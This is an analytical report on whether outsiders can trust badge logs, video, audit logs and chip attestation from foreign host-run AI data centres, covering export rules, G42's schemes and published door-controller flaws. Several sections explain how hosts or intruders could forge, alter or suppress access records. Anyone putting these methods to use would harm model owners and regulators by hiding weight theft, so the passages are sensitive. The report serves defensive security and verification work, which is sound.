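# Trustworthiness of access logs and attestation records kept inside host-controlled data centres

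## What do outsiders learn from a facility's own records, and who can change them?

A data centre records which doors opened, what passed in front of the cameras, and who logged in to which server. The company that runs the building uses these records mostly for routine administration, but they are often the only evidence available to an outsider with valuable property inside, and the company makes, stores or transmits nearly all of them. Accountants and arms inspectors know this problem well. It now matters for AI because expensive chips and trained models sit in other people's buildings, often abroad.

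Suppose a developer in California runs a model on servers in a building that a foreign company owns and staffs. The developer wants to know whether anyone opened rack 14 last night, because an intruder could have copied the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND, singles out the weights for two reasons. They condense everything that went into the training, including a reported $78 million for GPT-4, and a thief needs little more than some computing power and the model's general design to run a stolen copy without its maker's restrictions. Copying the weights also leaves the original file in place, so nothing would be missing the next morning.

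The developer here is a relying party, an outsider who must judge events in the building from its records. A chip maker or an export-control agency can also be a relying party. The foreign company is the host operator, which runs the building, its staff, its power and its network connection. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on treaties between states, uses the terms Verifier and Prover for these two roles. According to the report, satellites and spies can show that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is, but they give no reliable detail about what its computers do, so the Verifier needs the Prover's cooperation.

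### Four kinds of record

Four kinds of record bear on rack 14. The sample entries here are invented, with ordinary fields.

The badge log lists the door events that an electronic access control system records, such as `02:14:07, Hall 2 inner door, card 48213, granted`. If the rack has an electronic lock, the same log can include its openings. If the rack has a plain key lock, the log records entry to the hall but not the opening of the rack.

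Video comes as files with an index, with entries such as `camera 22, aisle C, 02:00–02:15, motion at 02:14:31`. People search the index to find the frames, which are the actual evidence.

The audit log is the record that a server, cluster or cloud platform keeps of what users and administrators did, with entries such as `02:21:50, admin-07, node 14-03, console login, success`. It records commands but little of what people physically do to the hardware. If somebody pulls out a drive, the log shows at most that a drive is gone.

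In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about its hardware and the software it is running, and the relying party checks that statement from a distance. An entry might read `security version 7; initial state 9f2c…e1; report data 51ab…08; signature; certificates`. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) describe the version that Intel's processors produce for a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the host's own software. Such a report identifies the software and authenticates the processor but, as they point out, contains no evidence of where the processor is. It also contains no record of people, so for rack 14 it could confirm that the right software is running this morning but not show who stood in the aisle.

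### From the event to the reader

Each of these records passes through the same stages. For a badge entry, someone holds a card to the door (the event) and a scanner picks up the card's number (the sensor). A controller unlocks the door or leaves it locked, and writes a line to a log (the recording device). The line goes into a database (storage), and an extract is sent to California (transmission), where an analyst opens it (the reader). Attestation follows the same stages but involves less storage, since the chip usually produces a report on request. The event is the loading of software, and the chip is both sensor and recording device.

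Who controls each stage depends on the arrangement. In a colocation building, the host operator rents out space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. In a cloud region, a cloud company rents out computing from its own machines. The third arrangement is a cluster that the host both houses and administers. Contracts vary, but the usual division is this:

| Stage | Colocation building | Cloud region run by a US company | Cluster run by the host |
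|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Host's guards and technicians; tenant's visiting staff | Cloud company's staff and contractors; a landlord's guards if it leases | Host's staff |
| Sensor and recording device | Host for doors and cameras; tenant for servers | Cloud company; a landlord for outer doors if it leases | Host |
| Storage | Host for badge log and video; tenant for audit log | Cloud company, and a landlord for its own door and camera records | Host |
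| Transmission | Host's cabling, then local carriers | Cloud company's network, partly over local carriers | Host's network, then local carriers |
| Reader | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The attestation key, the secret key inside a chip that signs its reports, is the exception in all three columns. The chip is designed to keep that key from whoever owns the machine, which is why computer scientists rely on it so heavily. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) assumes that the host controls the storage, the devices and the software that creates the virtual machine, and concludes that trust can come only from remote attestation. *TrustMee* (2026) assumes that the cloud provider controls the operating system and the network but cannot obtain a report that misstates the machine's condition. These are starting assumptions, and neither paper sets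 out to show that a host who physically tampered with the hardware would fail.

A US developer can probably be comfortable with a US cloud company, since one familiar firm is responsible for most of the column. But the developer can see no more than before. Rezabek and colleagues note that tenants cannot see into the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among customers.

Who owns the sensor matters most, because the later stages can only preserve what the sensor recorded. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies the reverse of the developer's situation: the outsider installs and owns a tamper-evident power meter, and the operator controls everything behind it, including which jobs run and how power reaches them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes adding tamper-evident packaging and cameras around such meters to catch anyone bypassing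 them. Even with these protections, the operator still controls the activity being measured, and with a badge log it controls the sensor too.

### Four ways for a record to fail

Forging means recording something that did not happen. For example, a guard could log a visit by a maintenance contractor who was at home that night, so that an open rack appears to have an innocent explanation.

Someone can alter or delete a true record after the system has made it. For example, the log may have a line for card 48213 at 02:14, but a few hours later that line shows another card's number or is gone. A copy stored elsewhere before the change would expose it.

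Suppression happens before a record is made. If the camera in aisle C has no power from two until three, it records no footage of the visit. This leaves a gap, a period for which expected records are missing or late. The developer can see the gap but has to guess at the cause, because cameras also fail on their own.

Bypassing a sensor leaves no gap in its log. If someone walks into the hall behind a colleague whose card opened the door, or uses an entrance without a reader, every entry in the badge log is still true, but the log doesn't record that person's entry. A host can similarly bypass an attestation check with a relay, by passing a challenge meant for one machine to a different, genuine machine and returning its answer.

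Which remedies can work depends on whether a record was altered, never made, or forged from the start. Better storage helps against alteration, but it can't supply a record of a visit that no sensor caught, and it preserves forged entries along with true ones.

### Four strengths of adversary

The weakest adversary is a lone employee, such as a technician with a badge or an administrator with a password, who can do what the job allows but must hide it from colleagues. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints RAND's five-level scale of attackers, which runs from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to the top operations of the most capable states. Insiders share the middle level with teams of ten professionals with up to $1 million. Insiders have far less money and skill than these teams but much better access, and defending against either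 costs about the same.

The next case is an administrator, who has the passwords, working with a guard, who controls the doors. A relying party would normally check the audit log against the badge log for mismatches, but this pair can try to make the two logs agree.

The operator's management is a different kind of opponent because it buys the cameras, decides how long to keep the footage, employs both the administrator and the guard, and writes the covering letter when the developer asks for the logs. RAND's scale has no level for such an opponent, since it ranks attackers largely by what they can spend on obtaining someone else's secrets, and management already has access to the building.

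Rezabek and colleagues base their scheme on the expectation that a cloud provider won't attack its own machines, because it would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That seems fair for a very large cloud company, but the argument is weaker for a small host with one big customer.

An American prosecution gives some idea of the other case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) alleges that three men, two of them senior at a US server manufacturer, worked with executives of a Southeast Asian company. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which allegedly went on to China without a licence. The indictment describes false documents naming the company as end user, and thousands of non-working replica servers that the group set out for inspection.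 Before a visit by the US Department of Commerce, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports that the inspector did not see the real servers because they had already left. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), drawing on the same indictment, also describes a "friendly" auditor and false leases meant to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

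No court had tested these accusations when the department announced them. They also concern paperwork and props in a rented warehouse, so they are evidence of executives' willingness to deceive but little evidence of how easily anyone could falsify a badge log. However, surveillance cameras filmed the two men preparing the dummies, so people who control the documents can still leave a true record somewhere else.

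The strongest adversary is management backed by a state that controls the telecoms network. Its resources might resemble the fourth level of RAND's scale, which has about 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications. The fifth level has 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. But both levels mostly describe a foreign service breaking in by stealth. RAND warns that weights will be significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil, and the developer faces this situation if the host's government takes an interest. Such a state can hold up records on their way out and order employees to keep quiet, and it may also be able to attack the chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges that confidential computing, the family of chip features that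 includes attestation, is unlikely to withstand all state-level capabilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further and expects rival states to distrust much of a facility's hardware by default, including the supply chain behind it.

### Why ordinary standards stop at the second adversary

Organisations adopt security standards to protect themselves, so the standards mostly treat management as the party to protect. The American standards institute NIST publishes a widely used catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the catalogue's control on separation of duties is meant to reduce "malevolent activity without collusion", and it keeps the people who administer access control from administering audits. This works well against a lone employee, who now needs an accomplice,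 because a conspiracy is harder to assemble and more likely to leak.

A companion control on audit records, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, calls for protection against unauthorized access, modification and deletion, with an alert when any of these occurs. This can catch an administrator or guard who tampers with the records. But a deletion ordered by management is authorized, and the alert goes to people the organisation picked. *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), from the American accountants' institute (AICPA), warns of the same limit in companies' financial controls, which "collusion or improper management override" can defeat. So whatever the local law on keeping records may add, a developer can learn a fair amount about rogue employees from a host's certification to such a standard, but very little about the host itself.

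### Hashes, signatures and nonces

Most technical remedies for untrustworthy records combine three tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The function SHA-256 turns an input *x* of any length into a 256-bit value *H(x)*, and changing one digit of a badge entry gives a completely different value. Different inputs with the same hash must exist, but finding a pair would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far beyond any computer. Suppose the developer receives *H(L)* for last night's log *L* at dawn, and the host hands over a log *L′* a month later. The developer can compute *H(L′)* and compare the two hashes. A match means that the log has not changed since dawn. But hashing involves no secret, so a host that keeps both the log and its hash can edit the log and recompute the hash. Someone outside the facility must therefore have the hash before the edit.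 Even then, a match does not show that the log was accurate at dawn.

A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a signature from the private key and the message (in practice, its hash), and anyone with the public key can check that this key signed exactly this message. In Intel's scheme, the attestation key signs the report, and a chain of certificates leading back to Intel authenticates that key. A valid signature does not show that the content is true, and its value depends on who holds the private key. If the badge system's key sits on the host's own server, a valid signature on the log proves only that the log came from the host's system. The signature is still useful if the host later sends out a second version that contradicts the first, because the host cannot easily disown the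 log it signed.

A nonce is a fresh random number that the relying party sends with a request so that nobody can reuse an old answer. Without one, a host could save a validly signed attestation report from when the machine was in good order and present it again later. Rezabek and colleagues describe a 64-byte field in Intel's report that can carry the nonce, so the signature covers it with the rest of the report. If the relying party sends the nonce at 09:00:00 and a report containing it arrives at 09:00:02, some genuine chip signed that report within those two seconds. The nonce does not identify which building the chip is in, and it does not cover the time between requests.

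## What records must overseas AI data centres keep, and who sees them?

The American text that goes furthest on this question has not applied to anyone since November 2026, and officials never enforced it before then. It is still worth studying because it shows what records a government asked foreign hosts to keep, and because at least one large Gulf operator says it draws on the same catalogue of security controls as the text.

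### The guidelines for validated data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the guidelines in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* in January 2025. They accompanied the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework for licensing advanced chips worldwide. An operator could apply to become a "validated end user" and, once approved, receive chips under a standing authorisation. The guidelines were conditions of that status, so they did not bind a host that never applied.

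An approved host had to "generate logs and other records of usage", including use of outside programming interfaces and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The guidelines don't list the events or fields a log should contain, but they are more exact about chips. Every 1 February and 1 August, the host had to send the Bureau the quantities and types of chips installed at each facility and an account of any lost, damaged, moved or resold.

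The host had to keep "all records in conjunction with these conditions" for five years and hand them over when the Bureau asked, during an inspection or otherwise. That phrase probably covers badge logs, since the security standard behind the guidelines calls for them. It is less clear whether it covers camera footage. Five years of video from every aisle would be an enormous archive, and the drafters seem unlikely to have meant to require one without mentioning cameras.

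The host also had to cooperate with audits of its records and buildings, and to notify the Bureau whenever it failed to meet a requirement. The notification duty works if a guard or an administrator misbehaves and management finds out, but when management is at fault, the duty relies on management to report itself.

The main outside check was a yearly certificate from a third-party assessment organisation. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services used by its agencies, and had to have already certified a provider at FedRAMP's High level. Such a firm has much more to lose than the "friendly" auditor in the server indictment. But a yearly assessment mostly tests whether the host has working controls, and an assessor who samples the badge log has no particular reason to check the night when someone tampered with it.

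An earlier version of the programme relied more on promises from applicants. Under the October 2024 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, applicants submitted a logging and monitoring plan, described their policies on who could enter the data centre or log in to it, and agreed to on-site reviews by US officials. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) would have to approve each operator. Officials would therefore have known a lot about how a host planned to keep records before seeing any of them.

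### Whom the guidelines bind now

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. The law firm Covington noted in July 2026 that the administration had not yet formally rescinded the rule. The guidelines were still in the federal code in late August 2026. They included a deadline of 15 January 2026 for securing certain facilities that store model weights, which no official was prepared to enforce.

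The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the rule "has never been enforced". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the data-centre authorisation among the parts removed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the export classification for model weights was also removed, so the special conditions on storing weights no longer refer to anything. A developer can still copy the old conditions into a contract with its host, but the Bureau no longer has a programme through which to impose them.

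### What the NIST controls ask for

The guidelines pointed to NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, for most of the detail on records. Each control has a basic text and a set of numbered enhancements. NIST sorts the controls and enhancements into low, moderate and high baselines, and FedRAMP High builds on the high one. Anything outside the baseline is optional unless a customer or regulator asks for it.

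Three controls matter most here. AU-9 protects audit information, PE-6 covers the monitoring of physical access, and PE-8 covers visitor records.

| Control | What it asks of the organisation | In the High baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9 | Protect audit logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change or deletion, and alert named staff | Yes |
| AU-9(1) | Write the logs to hardware that cannot overwrite them | No |
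| AU-9(2) | Store the logs on a physically separate system | Yes |
| AU-9(3) | Protect the logs' integrity with cryptography | Yes |
| AU-9(4) | Let only a few privileged users manage logging | Yes |
| AU-9(5) | Require two people to approve moving or deleting logs | No |
| PE-6 | Monitor physical access and review the access logs | Yes |
| PE-6(1) | Use intrusion alarms and surveillance equipment | Yes |
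| PE-6(3) | Record video of chosen areas, review it and keep it for a set time | No |
| PE-6(4) | Monitor access to the rooms that hold the equipment, as well as to the building | Yes |
| PE-8 | Keep and review records of visitors | Yes |
| PE-8(1) | Use automated systems to maintain and review those records | Yes |

A host certified at this level would have a decent badge log. A related control, PE-3, requires a log of physical access at the entrances and exits that the organisation specifies, and PE-6(4) extends monitoring to the server hall. The baseline doesn't require electronic locks on racks, so the log might not cover rack 14. The baseline also calls for surveillance equipment, but the enhancement that requires an organisation to keep its video recordings is optional.

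The audit log gets stronger protection, but all of that protection stays inside the organisation. AU-9(2) requires a copy of the log on a separate system, which can be in the same building and belong to the same company. FedRAMP requires the copy to be made at least once a week, so only the original may exist for several days. AU-9(3) requires cryptography, but doesn't require anyone outside the organisation to hold the hash or the key.

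Requiring a second approval, one of the two optional enhancements to AU-9, has the same weakness as separation of duties, since a manager can instruct both people. The other, write-once hardware, is harder to get around because staff cannot overwrite a record, no matter who orders them to.

The Bureau could have made either of these compulsory. It named nine controls in the guidelines on top of FedRAMP High, including round-the-clock guards and tests in which hired people try to get past the physical barriers. None of the nine comes from the audit family. The drafters seem to have worried more about intruders than about a host that alters its own records.

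### What G42 has announced, and what it is running

The best-known arrangement now in use is in the United Arab Emirates. It involves G42, a state-backed Abu Dhabi AI company partly owned by Microsoft, and its cloud division, Core42. They have two schemes with similar names but very different standing.

The older one is the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls for the American chips in G42's data centres. G42 described it in the present tense in a February 2026 announcement, saying that it "includes" physical and logical access controls, staff screening, and continuous monitoring and logging, and that its controls are "aligned with" US standards, including the principles of SP 800-53. Alignment with principles is a looser claim than FedRAMP High certification. G42 didn't say in the announcement how long it keeps the logs, who outside the company receives them, or whether an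 independent assessor has tested any of the controls.

The Assurance Compute Framework was the new part of that announcement, and G42 described it as an "intent to develop and implement". Its main part is to be a Common Operating Picture, a continuous view of where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 also intends to track the use of computing power with cryptography, but it gave no design, so it's hard to judge what the cryptography would prove.

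American officials praised the plan more than its wording justified. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the picture could give US policymakers "total transparency" about access to G42's clusters. He also called it a voluntary pilot that G42 had "agreed to build". If G42 assembles the picture from its own door systems and servers, US officials would see that data much sooner than under the old guidelines, but they would still be relying on G42's data.

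Later news mostly concerns the first scheme. In July 2026 Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, denied that easier access to chips would lead the company to relax its controls. He said "we are still going to implement what we designed", according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), and that the environment came out of an assurance agreement between governments and advice from Washington and Microsoft. In November G42 told EnterpriseAM, for *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), that it would keep complying with "all applicable requirements". Neither Al Kaissi nor G42 said in these statements that the Common Operating Picture had started running.

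The Regulated Technology Environment is probably operating in some form, because American chips have been arriving since at least May 2026 and officials in both countries have praised the scheme. The only public evidence for its logging is still G42's own description. The only public evidence for the newer framework is its announcement and the officials' praise.

### Do licence-free chips come with a duty to log?

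In July 2026 the Bureau made access to chips much easier for selected buyers in the UAE. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the following can receive advanced AI chips there without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces
- G42 and Core42
- eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI) and their subsidiaries

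The rule doesn't require any of them to keep badge logs, audit logs or attestation reports. It mentions record-keeping only for shipments made under licences and licence exceptions, and those are records of exports. G42 and Core42 now receive their chips without a licence or a licence exception.

In February G42 presented the Regulated Technology Environment as a way to meet "license obligations", and governments can attach record-keeping conditions to a licence. New chips for G42 no longer need a licence, so for those chips a developer has only the company's word and whatever the governments agreed between themselves. Those agreements may be substantial. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* describes the 2025 chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia as including strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of end users.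 These requirements could well include a logging duty, but a developer can't rely on a duty whose terms it hasn't seen.

The Bureau still has some leverage under the rule. It keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and ordinary restrictions on prohibited uses and users still apply. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the companies become American or the Bureau renews the approvals. EnterpriseAM reported that export-control experts were baffled by the condition that the companies become American. A renewal would be an obvious time to ask publicly for logging terms.

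Under the November rule, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. To show that it had no such knowledge, the exporter must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including their ownership. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the exporter must keep records of those checks. On Holland & Knight's reading, if the data centre refuses to provide the information, the exporter is presumed to have known.

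Since the July approvals don't override restrictions of this type, the duty should also cover sales to G42. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also puts obligations on foreign operators that already hold the chips, which the firm regards as an apparent expansion of the Bureau's authority. The resulting records would show who rents the machines but not who physically accesses them, and a customer could avoid detection by using a convincing shell company.

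### Who holds the original, and how late a copy arrives

In every one of these arrangements the host or its tenant makes the first record and keeps the original.

| Record | Holder of the original | Who gets a copy | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge log, visitor records and usage logs under the 2025 guidelines (now void) | Host | The Bureau | On request, for up to five years |
| Chip count under the same guidelines | Host | The Bureau and other agencies | Twice a year |
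| Security certificate under the same guidelines | Assessor and host | The Bureau | Once a year |
| Logs in G42's Regulated Technology Environment | G42 | Not public | Not public |
| G42's Common Operating Picture (announced only) | G42 | US officials | Continuously, once built |
| Customer checks under the November 2026 rule | Data centre | Exporter, then the Bureau on request | Before the chips ship |

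The delays matter because they give a host time to alter its records before anyone else has a copy. Under the guidelines, a chip that left the building on 2 February would first have been missing from the count due on 1 August, unless the host reported it sooner. The badge log had no delivery date, so if the Bureau had asked in September for the previous October's entries, the host would have held the only copy for eleven months.

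Under the rules in the table, records go to government agencies and, since November, to chip exporters. None of the rules entitles the developer in California, which owns the model, to see records of who opened the door to Hall 2. The developer has to negotiate for those records in its contract with the host, including how soon it must receive a copy.

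## Can a host falsify a badge log?

A host can falsify a badge log, probably with no more technical skill than its administrators use every day. The host issues the badges, owns the database and decides how long to keep the entries. Published research on badge systems mostly concerns intruders, who lack this control and must first defeat some protection. The research is still useful to a relying party because it shows how rarely the equipment checks where its information came from.

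### How a card becomes a log entry

*Hands-Free Lockpicking*, by Stockenreitner and Schober of the security consultancy SEC Consult, describes the equipment that produces entries like the earlier one, `02:14:07, Hall 2 inner door, card 48213, granted`. This equipment is much the same whoever makes it.

The reader beside the door picks up the card's number by radio and sends it by cable to the controller, a small computer that looks up what the card may open. The controller should sit on the secure side of the wall. A central server collects events from all the controllers and stores them in a database, along with staff names, badges and permissions. Some locks have no permanent network connection and keep events in their own memory to pass on later, so an entry that arrives hours late is not suspicious in itself.

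Many doors also have a sensor that detects whether they are open. *A Door Isn't a Door When It's Ajar*, from the security company Trellix, describes one common product whose monitoring screen lists accepted badges, refused badges, cards in the wrong format, doors opened without a card ("forced open") and doors left open ("held open").

An entry for card 48213 means that the system accepted a credential with that number at the recorded door and time. It doesn't identify the person carrying the card, who could be the owner, a colleague who borrowed it or a thief. A PIN or fingerprint reader narrows down who it was, and a camera above the door may too. But the host sets the PINs and enrols the fingerprints, so those checks depend on the host, as the card does.

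### Cards that anyone can copy

According to Stockenreitner and Schober, the reader in many systems reads only a fixed number from the card. Any device that transmits the same number will open the door, and a copier needs to read the original card only once. Newer cards resist copying because they contain a secret key. The reader sends a nonce (a number used only once), and the card uses the key to compute the answer, so a recorded answer won't work the next time.

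Some older cards are poorly encrypted. In March 2024 a team led by Ian Carroll and Lennert Wouters published flaws in Saflok, a hotel lock made by the Swiss company dormakaba. Schneier on Security's *Security Vulnerability in Saflok’s RFID-Based Keycard Locks* (2024) reports that the flaws affected 3 million doors in 13,000 properties across 131 countries. The team exploited weaknesses in dormakaba's encryption and in MIFARE Classic, the type of card the locks used. An attacker with one card from a hotel could forge cards for any door there. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-29916* (2024) records that even an expired card would work, partly because the system derived its keys from the card's ID number alone.

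The repair was slow because hotels had to update or replace every lock and reissue every card. The researchers estimated in March 2024 that hotels had updated or replaced about 36% of the affected locks, according to Security Affairs' *Unsaflok flaws allow to open millions of doors using Dormakaba Saflok electronic locks*. The researchers advised worried hotels to check the entry logs inside the locks. The logs could reveal an unusual opening, but a good copy of a card produces the same entry as the original, so they might well point to the wrong person.

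Data centres don't normally use hotel locks, but their cards may have similar faults. In a conference talk on access control, *OSDP & PACS*, Højgaard (2023) complained that installers were still putting in old MIFARE cards and old wiring. Even if a card can't be copied, someone with equipment near it may be able to relay its signal to the door reader, opening the door while the card is in its owner's pocket somewhere else.

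Weak cards also give the host an excuse. If the developer asks about card 48213, the host can reply that someone must have cloned it, which is quite plausible for an old card but much less so for a modern one. A developer negotiating a contract therefore has a reason to insist on modern cards even if it doesn't expect an intruder.

### The cable behind the reader

For decades, most badge readers sent card numbers to the controller over Wiegand wiring, which has no encryption. A device attached to the cable could send a valid number with no card present, and the controller would log it as an ordinary card read.

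The replacement is the Open Supervised Device Protocol (OSDP), an international standard since 2020. It supports AES-128 encryption, which is strong and widely used, and monitors the wiring (IT Brew, *The new standard for door access control might not be all it’s cracked up to be*, 2023). Properly set up, the encryption gives fairly good assurance that a message received by the controller came from a reader with the right key.

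OSDP's protection depends heavily on how it is set up. In 2023 researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox presented a series of weaknesses in OSDP equipment. The response from the standard's sponsor, Security Industry Association's *Black Hat 2023 Session Underscores Importance of Implementing OSDP Properly* (2023), describes them as weaknesses in one implementation and promises revisions in the next version. A buyer who asks only for "OSDP" may also get a system that supports encryption but doesn't use it. In any case the host chooses the installer and can replace a reader, so encrypted wiring gives the developer little protection against the host.

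### Controllers that fail to report

The best demonstration of a door opening without a log entry comes from Trellix, whose researchers examined HID Mercury panels in 2022. More than 20 companies sell these door controllers as part of their own products, and hospitals, schools, transport operators and government bodies use them. The researchers found eight flaws. Four were new, and HID had already patched the other four but never published them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An attacker could use six of the eight over a network without logging in, and the worst received the maximum severity score of 10.

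The researchers combined two of the flaws to take full control of a panel and run their own program on it. They had a contractor build a full-size door with standard wiring, then opened it from a house a few hundred miles away. They kept the panel from reporting the opening and made it look like someone leaving, which the system did not log, so the server received no message. The researchers wrote in Trellix's series that they could come and go "without any forensic evidence whatsoever". That is fair for the badge system they tested, although a camera would have filmed the door.

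HID confirmed that all the companies using its boards were exposed on certain models. In a statement carried by My TechDecisions, it said it had acted quickly once it learned of the flaws. Carrier, which sold the panel the team tested, published firmware fixes. Carrier's *Product Security Advisory* (2022) notes that older generations of the controllers were not affected. One flaw had no patch when Trellix first published its list, but all eight had patches by the end of the series. However, a patch only works once the host installs it, and an outsider reading a badge log usually does not know which firmware produced it.

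The panel was also on the US government's list of approved products, but the researchers warned that such labels don't necessarily reflect rigorous testing. The same caution applies when a host offers a security certificate in place of its logs.

In August 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published six flaws in a family of door controllers from Johnson Controls. According to CISA's advisory, *Johnson Controls iSTAR Ultra, iSTAR Ultra SE, iSTAR Ultra G2*, an attacker could use them to modify the controller's firmware and enter the space behind the door. On two models, the start-up check skipped parts of the firmware, which could therefore contain malicious code. Johnson Controls had fixed or reduced four of the six flaws in a 2024 update.

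The remaining two flaws require physical access to the controller, and one of them affects every version of all five models. The installation manual for one model addresses this risk by requiring the controller to be installed in a restricted, protected area. That helps against intruders, but the host can enter the area. Firmware checks are one of the few parts of a badge system that could restrain a host as well as an intruder, because the manufacturer decides what counts as genuine firmware. These two flaws would be a serious concern for a relying party that wanted to collect events directly from the controllers, before they reached the host's server.

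### Forged entries in the central log

Stockenreitner and Schober's research bears even more directly on forgery. In January 2026 they published more than 20 vulnerabilities in a dormakaba system built around software called exos 9300. Its users are mostly large European organisations, including energy companies and airport operators.

The exos server accepted reports of door events without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could reach it over the building's network could add a log entry, choosing the door, the badge number and a past or future date. They could also choose which identity check the entry recorded, including a fingerprint check that never took place. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59090* (2026), the public record of this flaw, likewise describes the creation of "arbitrary access log events". The same service gave out the PINs meant to stop people from using a borrowed card.

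Network access was not always hard to get. The researchers found a few dozen of the controllers reachable from the internet and noticed others under the benches in the check-in area of a large European airport. Even an honest host running an old version of this system therefore could not be sure who had written a given line of its log.

dormakaba has fixed most of these flaws or published instructions for dealing with them. The main remedy is to have the server and the controllers prove their identities to each other with certificates. The older generation of controllers lacks the computing power for this, so customers who want it have to replace the hardware. The customer can also issue the certificates itself. That shuts out intruders reasonably well, but it leaves the host able to approve any device it likes as a genuine controller.

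It is hard to know whether competing products are any better because, as Stockenreitner and Schober point out, outsiders can rarely buy these systems to test them. They could test exos only because SEC Consult had chosen it for its own office in 2017 and had the equipment left over when it moved out in 2023. A product may have no published flaws only because nobody has examined it. A flaw in another central system, Johnson Controls' C-CURE 9000, became public in July 2026. According to CISA's summary, reproduced in viry.cz's *CVE-2026-21655*, an attacker with network access could run their own code on the server. Such an attacker could presumably alter the records there too.

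### What an administrator can do without a flaw

An administrator needs none of this, because the management software is designed to let them add people, issue badges and set the rules for each door. Four of an administrator's ordinary powers affect how far the log can be trusted as evidence.

The administrator can create a false identity. If the host enrols a maintenance contractor who doesn't exist and gives the badge to someone else, every later entry for that badge records a real door opening under a false name. No technical test of the log would detect this.

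An administrator's second power is to change existing records, which may not require editing the log. Door events in exos carry only a badge number, and names are kept in the staff records. If the administrator reassigns card 48213 from one employee to another, last month's entries may appear to describe a different person. A hash of the event log taken at dawn would still match, so the developer would also need a hash of the cardholder list from the same morning to catch the change.

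Changing a controller's clock can be as useful to a host as changing the log entries. In exos, the date arrives as part of the event message, so a controller with the wrong time produces entries with the wrong time. If somebody sets a controller back by three hours, a visit at 02:14 is logged at 23:14 the previous day, perhaps during a scheduled maintenance shift. Clocks also drift by accident, so the host can blame the discrepancy on drift.

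Finally, an administrator with the right permissions can shorten how long the system keeps entries. If the period is cut from a year to 30 days, the server automatically deletes the older entries, and no individual deletion looks suspicious. Privacy rules often give a company a respectable reason to keep records of staff movements only briefly. The developer can protect itself only by fixing the retention period in its contract and requesting the log well before that period ends.

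Using any of the four powers should leave a trace in the management software's record of changes, if the host keeps one. This helps against an administrator acting alone, provided a manager reads the record. But in exos, anyone with an account on the server could work out the password to a database login that the software used. A change made through that login would not identify the person responsible.

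### The host starts where an intruder hopes to finish

An intruder has to defeat the badge system, whereas the host only has to operate it.

| Part of the system | What an intruder needs | What the host can do anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Card | A copied, stolen or relayed card | Issue another badge |
| Reader and cable | Access to the cable, with weak or no encryption | Replace the reader and its key |
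| Controller | A software flaw or physical access | Reconfigure it or switch it off |
| Database | A flaw or a stolen password | Log in as administrator |

Better cards, encrypted cables and prompt patches make a badge log harder for intruders to falsify, but barely hinder the host. They are still worth having because they reduce the number of suspects. If the log was very hard for intruders to alter, a false entry probably came from the host or its staff.

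There is much less evidence that anyone does this. The publications above describe demonstrations, not real incidents. dormakaba said it was unaware of any reported exploitation of the hotel-lock flaw, according to SecurityWeek. CISA had received no reports of attacks on the Johnson Controls flaws, and GCVE lists the exploitation status of the exos forgery flaw as "none". But these notices cover only attacks that use a particular software flaw, so they would never include a host editing its own database, which requires no flaw. The nearest thing to a real case is the alleged server diversion, in which the accused are said to have swapped labels and forged paperwork.

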